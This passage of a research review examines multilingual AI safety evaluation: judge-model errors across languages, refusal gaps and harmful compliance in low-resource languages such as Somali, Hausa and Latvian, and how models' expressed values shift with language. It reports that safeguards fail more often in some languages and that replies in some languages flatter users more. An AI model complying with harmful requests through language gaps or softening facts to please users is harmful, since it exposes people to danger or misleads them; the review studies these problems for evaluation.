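| Japanese replies, out of 400 | Model 1: judge | Model 1: annotators | Model 2: judge | Model 2: annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 359 | 319 | 389 | 370 |
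| Acceptable and a refusal | 67 | 152 | 150 | 224 |

The judge passed 59 replies that the annotators found unacceptable and rejected none that they found acceptable. It also missed 159 refusals. A study that relied on this judge would therefore overstate the share of acceptable replies in Japanese by 5 to 10 points, making the models look safer, and understate the refusal rate by about 20 points, making them look less safe.

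Across languages, the judge most often made mistakes when a reply opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. The institutes noticed that models tend to avoid blunt refusals in Farsi, Japanese, Korean and French, where they can seem rude. This may explain many of the missed refusals in Japanese.

The human labels have problems too. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have drawn them towards it, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher. One person labelled all the Telugu replies. In Korean, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again.

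A judge's errors distort a comparison most when they differ between the languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful replies to 20 percent of requests in both English and Telugu. If the judge catches 90 percent of the harmful replies in English but only 60 percent in Telugu, the measured rates would be 18 and 12 percent, and the model would seem safer in Telugu. If the judge instead mistook unfamiliar but harmless Telugu text for harmful text, the model would seem more dangerous in Telugu.

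Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, cites earlier findings that judges are especially inconsistent in low-resource languages. Mustafa and Wu report that WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, has an F1 score of 78.89 on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, but 2.32 on Tamil. They also describe a test in which Gemma 2B, a small model, labelled up to 40 percent of harmless text as toxic.

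Researchers can check a judge by having native speakers label a random sample in each language, since a judge that does well on average can still be unreliable in some languages. Zhang's judge agreed with human evaluators on whether a reply was safe in 93.2 to 96.6 percent of cases, but the sample had only 30 replies per language, and the evaluators used Google Translate for most of the languages other than English. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 replies in six African languages, and found that the judge agreed with them less in languages with fewer resources.

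### Forced yes-or-no answers

Questions about politics and values often allow only a few fixed answers. These are easy to count, but they can make confusion or a habit of agreeing look like an opinion. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums using official summaries in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and told them to answer only yes or no.

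In German, Mistral Large said yes to 8 of the 48 proposals, or 17 percent. In Romansh, its published yes rate is 82 percent, but it refused to answer about 20 of the questions (42 percent), so it said yes to about 23 of the roughly 28 it answered. The size of the gap between the languages depends on how the refusals are counted.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Yes rate in Romansh | Gap from German |
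|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 23 of 28 (82%) | 65 points |
| Count them as no | 23 of 48 (48%) | 31 points |
| Count them as yes | 43 of 48 (90%) | 73 points |

The gap is at least 31 points no matter how Mistral would have answered the questions it refused, so it does answer differently in Romansh. But less than half of the published 65-point gap is certain. The study also counted ambiguous and multi-paragraph answers as refusals, so some of the 20 may have been attempts to answer in the wrong format.

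It is harder to tell whether the gap reflects political values. In German, Mistral rejected 78 percent of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 88 percent where it was the conservative one, so it seems to have opposed change of any kind. In Romansh, it may simply have tended to answer yes. Researchers could test this by splitting the Romansh answers in the same way, or by reversing the question so that yes means keeping the current law.

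Refusals do not complicate GPT-5.4's 97.9 percent consistency across the four languages, but the model may have remembered the results of the votes. Its German answers matched the outcomes of 47 of the 48 votes, and nearly all the results were public before OpenAI released it in March 2026. A model that remembered the results would give the same answers in every language, whatever values it would otherwise express. The study found no significant drop in other models' accuracy on votes held after their release, but it had few such votes to check. The study also kept each vote's title in German in all four versions, which could make answers more alike across languages.

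The amount of information in the prompt can matter more than the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the German questions when given only a short summary, but 13 percent when given the full official booklet. With the short summary in Romansh, it refused 54 percent. A study that used only short summaries would find the 44-point gap between the two languages but miss the 85-point drop in German refusals with the longer text.

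### What a study should report

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends publishing separate results for each language, dialect and type of harm, along with how often graders disagreed. It also recommends testing the bare model separately from the finished product. A product may include a separate filter that blocks harmful requests, and if that filter works poorly in Hausa, the failure is weak evidence about the model's own training.

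Before blaming a gap on training data, a study should report at least:

- who translated the prompts, what errors native speakers found, and whether the gap persists with a second translation or with prompts written in the language
- separate rates of harmful, refused and irrelevant replies, for both harmful and harmless requests
- how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly flags replies in each language, according to speakers who have not seen its verdicts
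- for fixed-choice questions, the number of missing answers and the size of the gap under each way of counting them
- how much answers vary within one language, over repeated runs and different wordings
- whether the test used the bare model or a product with additional filters
- the amount, noise, topics and control of the training text in each language, and which languages post-training covered

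Repeated runs matter most in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that the same model is more likely to give a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. The joint exercise based its results on a single run per language. Information about training is the hardest to obtain, but without it, even a gap that remains after every other check could come from post-training.

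## Whether the refusal gap in current models follows the training data

In the 2024 tests of GPT-4, about a fifth of the replies in low-resource languages were harmful, compared with almost none in high-resource ones. Newer tests give no single comparable figure. Outside English, refusal rates drop by more than 90 percentage points, hardly change, or rise, depending on the model, the language and the way of counting. Most of the tests in small languages also use small models from 2024 or 2025.

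### Somali

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave 100 harmful requests in English and Somali to four open models, all released in 2024 and with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The English requests came from two widely used benchmarks, and Dahir, a native speaker, verified the Somali translations. A judge model labelled each reply as refused, complied or unclear, where unclear meant off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Dahir later added 50 harmless Somali requests to see whether the models could answer ordinary questions.

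| Model | English: refused | English: complied | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear | Harmless Somali requests answered on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 6% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 22% |

Refusals fell by 40 to 93 points from English to Somali, but harmful compliance rose only slightly, from 21 of 400 requests to 30 of 400 across all the models. Dahir read those 30 Somali replies and found nine in coherent Somali, all from Gemma. Most of the refusal gap therefore consists of unusable text. Qwen2.5 never stayed on topic when asked something harmless in Somali, so its failure to refuse is weak evidence about its safety training.

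Of the four models, Gemma was the best at Somali and refused most often, but it also wrote nearly all the harmful text that a Somali speaker could have used. A model may be most dangerous in a language it can write but has not learned well enough to refuse harmful requests reliably. Aya refused 34 percent of the harmless requests and only 5 percent of the harmful ones, so its refusals in Somali seem to have had little to do with harm. The two rates may not be fully comparable, because Dahir labelled the harmless set by hand and the judge model labelled most of the harmful set.

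The true gap may be smaller than these figures. The English requests, or close copies, may have been in the models' training data, whereas the Somali versions were new. A single person also verified the translations, checked the judge and labelled the replies that the judge did not classify.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* introduces LoDNA, a set of harmful requests in four African languages. Each request has two versions. For the literal one, native speakers corrected the output of Google Translate. For the localised one, they rewrote the request with the settings and phrasing of their own communities. The researchers then measured, inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, how much of the English refusal direction reappears in another language:

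retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100

Here r_en is the English direction and r_L is the direction calculated the same way for the other language. A score of 100 means that harmful and harmless requests in the other language are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A score of 0 means they do not separate along it, and a negative score means they separate in the opposite order. The table gives the scores for the literal versions.

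| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Localising the requests never changed a score by more than 3.2 points, so at this level local phrasing matters much less than the language. The amount of web text does not explain the order of the languages. Twi has far less text online than Hausa but scored higher in all three models. Swahili scored 27 in Llama but below zero in the other two. All three developers could draw on the same Swahili web text, so the difference must come from what they did with it, such as how much they kept, how they tokenized it or what post-training they added.

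These scores come from a single layer and do not match the models' output very well. The researchers also calculated how likely each model was to begin a reply with a standard refusal phrase. Averaged over models, the chance was highest in Hausa, at 3.6 percent for the literal versions, and about 0.2 percent in each of the other three languages, including Swahili. This measure would miss refusals that used unusual wording or switched into another language.

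Native speakers who read the replies found several kinds of failure. Mistral answered one harmful request in correct, coherent Swahili, which suggests that it understood the request and still did not refuse. AfriqueQwen, a Qwen model adapted for African languages, inserted Bible verses into its Twi answers. Scripture dominates many small web corpora, and this is one of the few cases where that skew appears directly in a model's output. AfriqueQwen also complied with harmful requests in English, so adapting a model to African languages does not by itself make its behaviour safe.

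### Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, is the only commercial model in this group of African-language tests. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the model refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers.

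With only 14 requests per language, the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three requests. The English requests were also blunt, while Faruna gave the others a cultural setting, so the comparison changes the framing along with the language. The scoring counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an English refusal phrase or was very short. A full, polite refusal in Yoruba could therefore count as compliance.

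Faruna defines the loss of refusal as 1 − (rate in the language / rate in English). By that formula the loss for Igala is 0.61, but the published figure of 0.55 is the difference between the two rates. Faruna interprets the order of the languages as a sign that refusal follows their presence online. That presence is estimated from Wikipedia and research datasets, but a count of web text might well rank Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa differently.

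### Twelve European languages

European languages allow a finer comparison, because they range from very large to fairly small and most tested models can write all of them. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* also reports results by language on its test set, RefusEU, for Meta's Llama 3.1 models as released in 2024. Language models wrote the requests separately in each of the twelve languages, and a request entered the set only if two safety classifiers both labeled it harmful. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful reply.

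| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| German | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| French | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Italian | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Spanish | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Portuguese | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Polish | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Slovak | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Czech | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Lithuanian | 15.4% | 4.9% |
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 7.4% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 5.6% |

In the 8B model, the average for the last six languages is 16.5 points higher than for the first six. In the 70B model, the difference is 2.8 points, and English does no better than Polish. Both models come from the same developer and year, so size alone can remove most of the gap, and scarce text need not make it permanent. Part of the remaining gap may come from the requests, which were not translations of one another and could be more provocative in some languages.

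The same researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. It gave harmful replies to at most 2 percent of requests in each of the twelve languages, and it almost always refused with the same English sentence. A developer can therefore get nearly equal refusal rates across languages without training a model to refuse in each one, but a Latvian user has to read English to understand the refusal.

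### What Anthropic publishes

Developers can usually test newer models than outside researchers can, but they test mostly in widely spoken languages. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), Sonnet 5 gave harmless replies to 96.65 percent of harmful requests and refused 0.59 percent of harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's website, the figures were 99.20 and 1.54 percent. Five other recent Claude models gave harmless replies to between 95.86 and 97.71 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt.

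Each of these figures pools all seven languages. If the languages had equal numbers of requests and six scored 99 percent, a pooled figure of 96.65 percent would mean the seventh scored only 82.6 percent. None of the seven is a language with little web text, so the results don't show how the models behave in Somali or Igala. The models also change quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer generation in November, less than five months after the Sonnet 5 card.

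### Separating the language from the model and the request

The study by Zhang and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to separate the effect of a language from those of the model and the request. In its statistical model, γ is a language's general difficulty, δ is a language model's adjustment for that language, and τ is a request's extra difficulty in it. The study tested 61 configurations of 16 models, and each configuration answered every request ten times. The models date from early 2024 to late 2025, and most are their companies' cheaper or faster ones.

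| Family | Configurations | Unsafe replies, all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

The GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the small amount of web text in those languages. The Grok and DeepSeek models were least safe in English, which has more web text and more safety examples than any other language. In the Grok models that answer without reasoning first, the unsafe rate was 35.4 percent in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali. In the Grok models that reason first, it was 10.0 percent in English and 6.8 percent in Bengali.

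Model families rank the languages differently. If refusal simply followed the supply of text, their rankings should be roughly the same. The differences suggest that developers' own choices affect refusal, but do not show which choices. The pattern is also less stable than the table suggests, because which models do worst in English evidently depends on the requests too. On a second set of requests, which Wang and colleagues built, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations.

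Zhang and colleagues also measured how well different facts predict whether a reply will be safe. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen safe reply above a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Language alone scored 0.531, while their full statistical model scored 0.940, or 0.888 without the τ terms. So for these commercial models, knowing that a request is in Swahili helps very little in predicting safety unless one also knows the model and the request. But Grok and GPT show opposite patterns that partly cancel out, so the 0.531 understates how much language matters within a single model family.

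Most of the study's evidence about causes comes from the τ terms. Language and type of harm together explain only 8.2 percent of their variation, so the extra difficulty they measure depends mainly on the particular request. The terms tended to be higher for requests about physical matters such as theft and weapons than for requests about discrimination. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali reviewed 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a request about American Social Security numbers.

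A single request can skew the results. One about stealing a car accounts for seven of the fifteen highest τ values. The Bengali version asks about warming the car up, and the researchers list it among the dataset's severe mistranslations. But the request was also an extreme case in Italian, Korean, Vietnamese, Thai, Swahili and Javanese, so the Bengali mistranslation cannot fully explain the pattern. The English version uses a slang term that may be an unusually clear warning sign, one that other languages lack.

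Two findings do connect τ to resources. First, the share of requests whose extra difficulty outweighs the general effect of the language was 44 percent in Javanese and 34 percent in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27 percent in the other seven languages. Second, a search for common patterns in the requests that become harder found one that loosely separates Chinese, Arabic and Italian from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Script is unlikely to explain this split, because the first three languages use three different scripts, and Swahili and Javanese share the Latin alphabet with Italian.

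Separating γ from τ requires some requests that are equally hard in every language. Without them, a language in which every request is a little harder can't be distinguished from one in which many requests are harder. The team used a statistical test to pick 40 such requests as anchors, and tried the method on simulated data. When half of the simulated requests were harder outside English and none were easier, 60 percent of the chosen anchors were wrong, which is worse than picking at random. With a mixture of harder and easier requests like the one in the real data, 27 percent were wrong. The first case is more worrying because it could well arise in a language that models understand poorly.

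Even a perfect split of the gap into γ and δ would not show which stage of training causes it. A shortage of web text or of safety examples would raise γ if every developer had it, and would show up in δ if only one did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap has several connected causes.

### Why the amount of text is hard to isolate

A language with more web text usually also has more safety examples, better machine translation and more accurate judges, and tokenizers usually split its words into fewer pieces. Somali and English differ in all of these ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of web text.

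Tokenization is the easiest of them to measure. On the requests that Dahir used, the four tokenizers needed about 1.09 tokens per word in English and between 2.20 and 2.51 in Somali. Splitting words into fragments may make it harder for a model to link them to what it learned about harm. Gemma fits this idea, with the fewest tokens per Somali word and the most refusals. Aya and Qwen2.5 do not, since Aya had the second-fewest tokens but the fewest refusals, and Qwen2.5 had the most tokens but the second-highest refusal rate. Four models are too few to settle whether tokenization affects refusals, and Somali is not among the 23 languages that Aya's developers trained it for.

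Few studies relate refusal to training text directly. In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 in the 24 official languages of the European Union. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, they found that attempts to get around the models' safeguards tended to succeed more often in languages with fewer resources. But resource level is a rough label, and languages with more resources tend to have more safety data and better translation as well as more text. Wang and colleagues used each language's share of training text, but they had to take the figures from an older model. The developers of the commercial models in these tests have not released the figures needed for a direct comparison.

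Llama 3.1 8B's better record in German than in Slovak could reflect either the amount of text in each language or Meta's attention to German. German has nearly eighteen times as many words as Slovak in FineWeb2. Meta also officially supports eight languages in Llama 3.1, including English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, but none of the other six in RefusEU.

Polish is more informative because it has plenty of web text but no official support. The 8B model gave harmful replies less often in Polish than in Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, so ample text, or what carries over from related work in other languages, seems to have been enough. It was not enough in Chinese, where Llama 3.3 gave unsafe replies more often than in officially supported Thai. However, the two tests used different requests and versions of Llama, and Polish is closer than Chinese to the languages Meta supports,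 in both alphabet and vocabulary. Refusals that the model learned in German or English may also have carried over better to Polish. If so, the effect of the distance between languages would need to be separated from the effect of the amount of text.

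## Whether expressed values shift with language, and whether they should match

If training text in different languages carries different values, the differences are likely to appear in a model's answers to questions such as whether to move away from ageing parents or report a colleague. Models answer such questions all the time, and their answers favour some priorities over others. A developer can list the requests that a model should refuse, but it is much harder to list the right answers to these questions.

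### Claude's conversations in twenty languages

The largest study of the values language models express in real use is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, with roughly 5,000 for each combination of model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) and language (the 20 most common on Claude.ai).

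The researchers started with 3,307 values that an earlier study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), had found in Claude's replies, and merged them into 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation. Some values tend to appear together, such as encouragement and positive framing, and the researchers used these patterns to reduce the list to four axes. The table shows which languages stood out at each end of each axis.

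| Axis | First end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most across languages in how they balanced warmth against rigour and candour against execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite and playful and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Dutch it readily admitted its own errors, while in Indonesian it tended to give polished, confident answers.

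People who write in Hindi may ask for different things than people who write in other languages, so the team adjusted for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. Users' age, profession and writing style could still differ between languages, and Anthropic names such signals as possible influences. Only an experiment with identical requests in every language would remove these differences.

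The labels are another weak point. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6 assigned them, so one of the models under study judged its own replies. If it labels polite Hindi phrasing as warm more often than equivalent English phrasing, Hindi replies will look warmer even when the advice is the same. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias.

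The four axes capture only about 15 percent of the variation left after the adjustments. Anthropic calls the differences between its models small compared with those between conversations. On depth, for example, Opus 4.7 averages 0.23 standard deviations above the mean and Sonnet 4.6 0.14 below. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would show more depth than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 60 percent of the time. A gap of that size between two languages would be hard to notice in a single reply.

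Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more text, or that some languages have a larger share of professional writing. English and Russian have more web text than almost any other language, which fits the first suggestion, but two languages are weak evidence.

### Survey questions

Claude could be warmer in Hindi without taking a different moral position. Survey questions test positions more directly and allow comparison with people. If a model's Hindi answers resemble those of people in India, it has probably learned values from Hindi text. Hindi answers that stay close to the English ones suggest one shared set of values, learned mainly from English text or in post-training. If the answers vary without a clear pattern, poor comprehension or the wording of the questions is a more likely cause.

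*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 questions from two international surveys to ten models in 11 languages. Native speakers corrected the translations. The researchers paired each language with one country and told the models to answer "from the perspective of a human", because otherwise some replied that an AI doesn't need leisure time. The table compares the models' answers to 23 of the questions with those of people in the paired country and in the United States. Its figures are correlations averaged over the ten models.

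| Prompt language | Paired country | Match with people there | Match with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Russia | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Hindi | India | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Turkish | Turkey | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Farsi | Iran | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Portuguese | Brazil | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | China | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | Japan | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| German | Germany | 0.76 | 0.67 |
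| Dutch | Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.81 |

In seven of the ten languages, the models answered much more like Americans than like people in the paired country. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are exceptions mainly because people there answered similarly to Americans. Answers to Russian prompts matched Russian opinion less well than answers to Hindi prompts matched Indian opinion (0.41).

Changing the prompt language changed the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but most of that change had little to do with how opinion differs between countries. On individual questions, the average correlation with those differences was 0.23 when only the language changed, compared with 0.44 when an English prompt asked for the view of, say, a Turkish person. The models had therefore learned something about Turkish opinion, but asking in Turkish did little to make their answers reflect it.

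Random variation explains little of this, because a model gave its most common answer in 87 percent of repeated runs, and the rate hardly depended on the language. The languages covered in post-training do not explain it well either. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.1 for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet the model's answers matched opinion in the Netherlands and Japan much better than in India and Brazil.

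On a few subjects, the models' answers did follow local opinion. The correlation was 0.55 for the importance of religion, 0.54 for sex before marriage and 0.62 for casual sex. Wording may explain part of the last figure. The German questionnaire translated "casual sex" as something like sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, which sounds less acceptable. People and models answered the same German question, so both may have reacted to that wording.

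Religion and sexual morality also stand out in newer models as topics on which answers vary with language. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models. The models scored each topic from 0 to 100 for how important and positive it is for society, 20 times in each of four languages. In Arabic, they generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech varied less.

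This looks like a shift towards the values of Arabic speakers. But GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, which the same explanation does not obviously cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times it was asked in Hindi.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared a single older model, GPT-4o-mini, with survey data from many more countries. They asked the model how far acts such as tax evasion, abortion and suicide can be justified, in the languages the surveys had used. The model's answers varied by language, but they showed a smaller gap between rich Western countries and the rest than the surveys did. Gaps within each group were about the same as in the surveys or slightly larger.

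How much the answers converged depended on the subject. The model condemned bribery and fare-dodging almost uniformly, and more harshly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, its answers clustered around Western values. On political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's do. The paper interprets a negative gap inconsistently, taking it to mean that the model is stricter than local opinion on one group of questions and more permissive on another, but the convergence doesn't depend on which interpretation is right.

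In all these tests, how a question is asked could matter as much as the language. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that prompting and sampling methods significantly affect how closely models seem to match human answers. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) tried to separate the two influences. They took 24 questions that human translators had already put into eight European languages for a values survey, and created 5,760 versions of each by varying the language, the order of the options and small formatting details.

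Labat and colleagues tried 30 or more open models, but most were too inconsistent to study. Only seven gave their most common answer more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random choice. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59 percent. It almost always gave the same answer on whether employers should prefer men to women, but its answers varied widely on whether people have a duty to have children. All the consistent models answered some questions differently in different languages, and these differences remained when the options were reordered. Labat and colleagues conclude that models have neither one fixed set of values nor a separate set for each language.

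### Moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas are closer to what users ask. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave dilemmas to 13 open models in six languages and compared the models' verdicts with the majority judgment of native speakers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Bad translation cannot explain this order, because the human judgments came from speakers of each language.

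The models clearly did not adopt the values of Hindi speakers, but a low score has several possible causes. A model might misread the Hindi, or apply priorities learned from English text to cases that Hindi speakers see differently. The Hindi annotators may also have disagreed more among themselves.

One model, Qwen 3.5 27B, gave explanations that varied less across languages than its verdicts did. It mostly weighed consequences in five of the languages and emphasised duty in Hindi. Farid and colleagues also searched training data for text resembling more than 26,000 responses and found that only about 3 percent of the wording was copied. Simple repetition is therefore unlikely, though a model can learn a priority from its training text without quoting it.

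If a model reaches a different verdict in Chinese, the cause might be how it reads a Chinese story or how it reasons in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated these effects by mixing the languages, for instance by having a model read a story in English and reason about it in Chinese. They used 847 dilemmas from an English-language forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection.

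Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model blames the narrator of an English story 40 percent of the time when it reasons in English and 33 percent when it reasons in Chinese. For the same story in Chinese, the figures are 38 and 30 percent. Changing the story's language moves the rate by an average of 2.5 points, while changing the language of the reasoning moves it by an average of 7.5.

Across the nine models that could do all four combinations, the actual averages were 3.5 points for the story and 7.2 for the reasoning. Misreading the Chinese text is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and the ratio held when the team switched to Google Translate. However, some instructions told the model it was a native Chinese speaker, so this assigned identity may explain part of the effect.

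Working in Chinese also did not bring the models' verdicts closer to Chinese judgments. On the Chinese dilemmas, annotators blamed the narrator half the time, while the models did so only 30 percent of the time. Most models became even more lenient in Chinese.

If the language of reasoning matters this much, a model that always reasons in English should give similar answers in every language. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, Piper (2025) put 15 professionally translated questions to three chatbots in six languages, and nearly all the answers were secular and liberal. When a user wrote that her husband had hit her, every chatbot in every language told her that it was not her fault. After noticing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English before replying in another language, Piper suspected that this made its answers similar across languages.

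DeepSeek was an exception on the subject of protests. When asked about joining one, it tried to dissuade the user in Chinese but not in English. ChatGPT did not do this in Chinese, so Chinese web text alone does not explain the difference well.

### Scripture and expressed values

Topic skew should be easiest to detect in languages whose corpora are mostly scripture, as many of the smallest corpora in FineWeb2 are. The surveys provide little evidence about these languages, since they mostly cover national languages with far more varied text. Arabic answers that favour religion can't replace that evidence, because Arabic has plenty of news and conversation online.

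There is little direct evidence. Language models trained on JW300, a collection of text from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, tend to complete ordinary sentences with biblical language, and AfriqueQwen's answers in Twi also include Bible verses. But speech recognition models that Meta trained on readings of the New Testament in more than 1,000 languages showed only a small bias towards religious words.

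This evidence settles little about chat models. A model trained almost entirely on JW300 has learned few other phrases. A speech model must transcribe the audio, so it has little freedom to add religious content, whatever it was trained on. A chat model falls between the two, because it also learns from other languages and from post-training. Quoting a verse is also a matter of wording, and a model could cite Proverbs in Twi while still giving the same advice about divorce as it gives in English.

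Researchers could test the link by training two copies of a model on equal amounts of text in one such language, one copy mostly on scripture and the other on news and conversation. They would then ask both copies about marriage, debt and obedience to parents. For many of these languages, though, there isn't enough news or conversation available to train the second copy.

### Should the values match?

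Piper argues that models should express the same values in every language. When a chatbot says that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does, she thinks the answer is right and that the chatbot should give it in Hindi too. She also likes the idea that people who use the same model share one reality. Consistency also has practical advantages. A bilingual user would get the same advice in either language, and tests in English would reveal more about how a model behaves in other languages.

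The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the values. Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that specific groups of people write the principles developers train models to follow, so the models may reflect those groups' culture. Piper accepts that her own society's perspective is not neutral but does not think this makes every answer equally good.

Supporters of local adaptation start from the same difficulty. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) criticises most earlier work for treating human preferences as if they were all alike. Vicario and colleagues warn that a model whose morals differ from its users' could shift public opinion, and that models could make moral views more uniform.

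Adapting a reply to the user's language can also just make it more useful. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude's replies in six languages read like translations of English templates. A grieving Romanian could reasonably expect to hear about *parastas*, the Orthodox memorial service, and *coliva*, the boiled wheat that mourners share at it, but Claude's Romanian replies mentioned neither.

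But a language is a poor guide to a person's values. Arabic and Spanish are each spoken in many countries, and speakers within one country disagree. When Piper asked ChatGPT what a parent who does not "believe in" homosexuality should say to a gay son, it advised listening and support in every language. A model that followed majority opinion might give worse advice to the families that need good advice most. Where a government controls the press, the "local values" a model learns from text may partly be the government's. Adaptation can also produce caricature. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Llama sometimes began its answers with "Comrade" when answering as a Russian.

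The shifts that researchers have measured so far are hard to defend, whether one thinks a model's values should stay the same across languages or reflect those of each language's speakers. They make models less consistent and mostly don't bring them closer to the speakers' values.

Under a middle position, a model would refuse to help with serious harm and report the same facts in every language, but its politeness, examples and references to local institutions could differ. Vicario and colleagues make part of this distinction when they separate questions with a verifiable answer, where consistency is clearly desirable, from judgments that rest on social norms. The position fits much of what Anthropic measured, since few people would object to a more courteous tone in Hindi.

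Manner and substance are not always separable, though. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. If the Hindi reply is kinder but still points out that the business would run out of money in six months, only the manner has changed. If Claude leaves that out to be kind, the Hindi speaker may lose their savings. Counting warm and rigorous values cannot distinguish these cases. A developer could distinguish them by planting the same serious flaw in plans written in each language and checking how often the replies mention it.

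## Whether filtering the training text changes how models behave

The most direct way to test whether training text changes a model's behaviour is to train two models on different text and compare them. Developers do this whenever they design a quality filter. They train one small model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, and keep the filter if the first model scores better. These comparisons now cover dozens of languages, but nearly all of them use exams. They measure whether a filter makes a model more knowledgeable, but not whether it changes what the model refuses or how it writes about politics.

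### Rules fitted to each language

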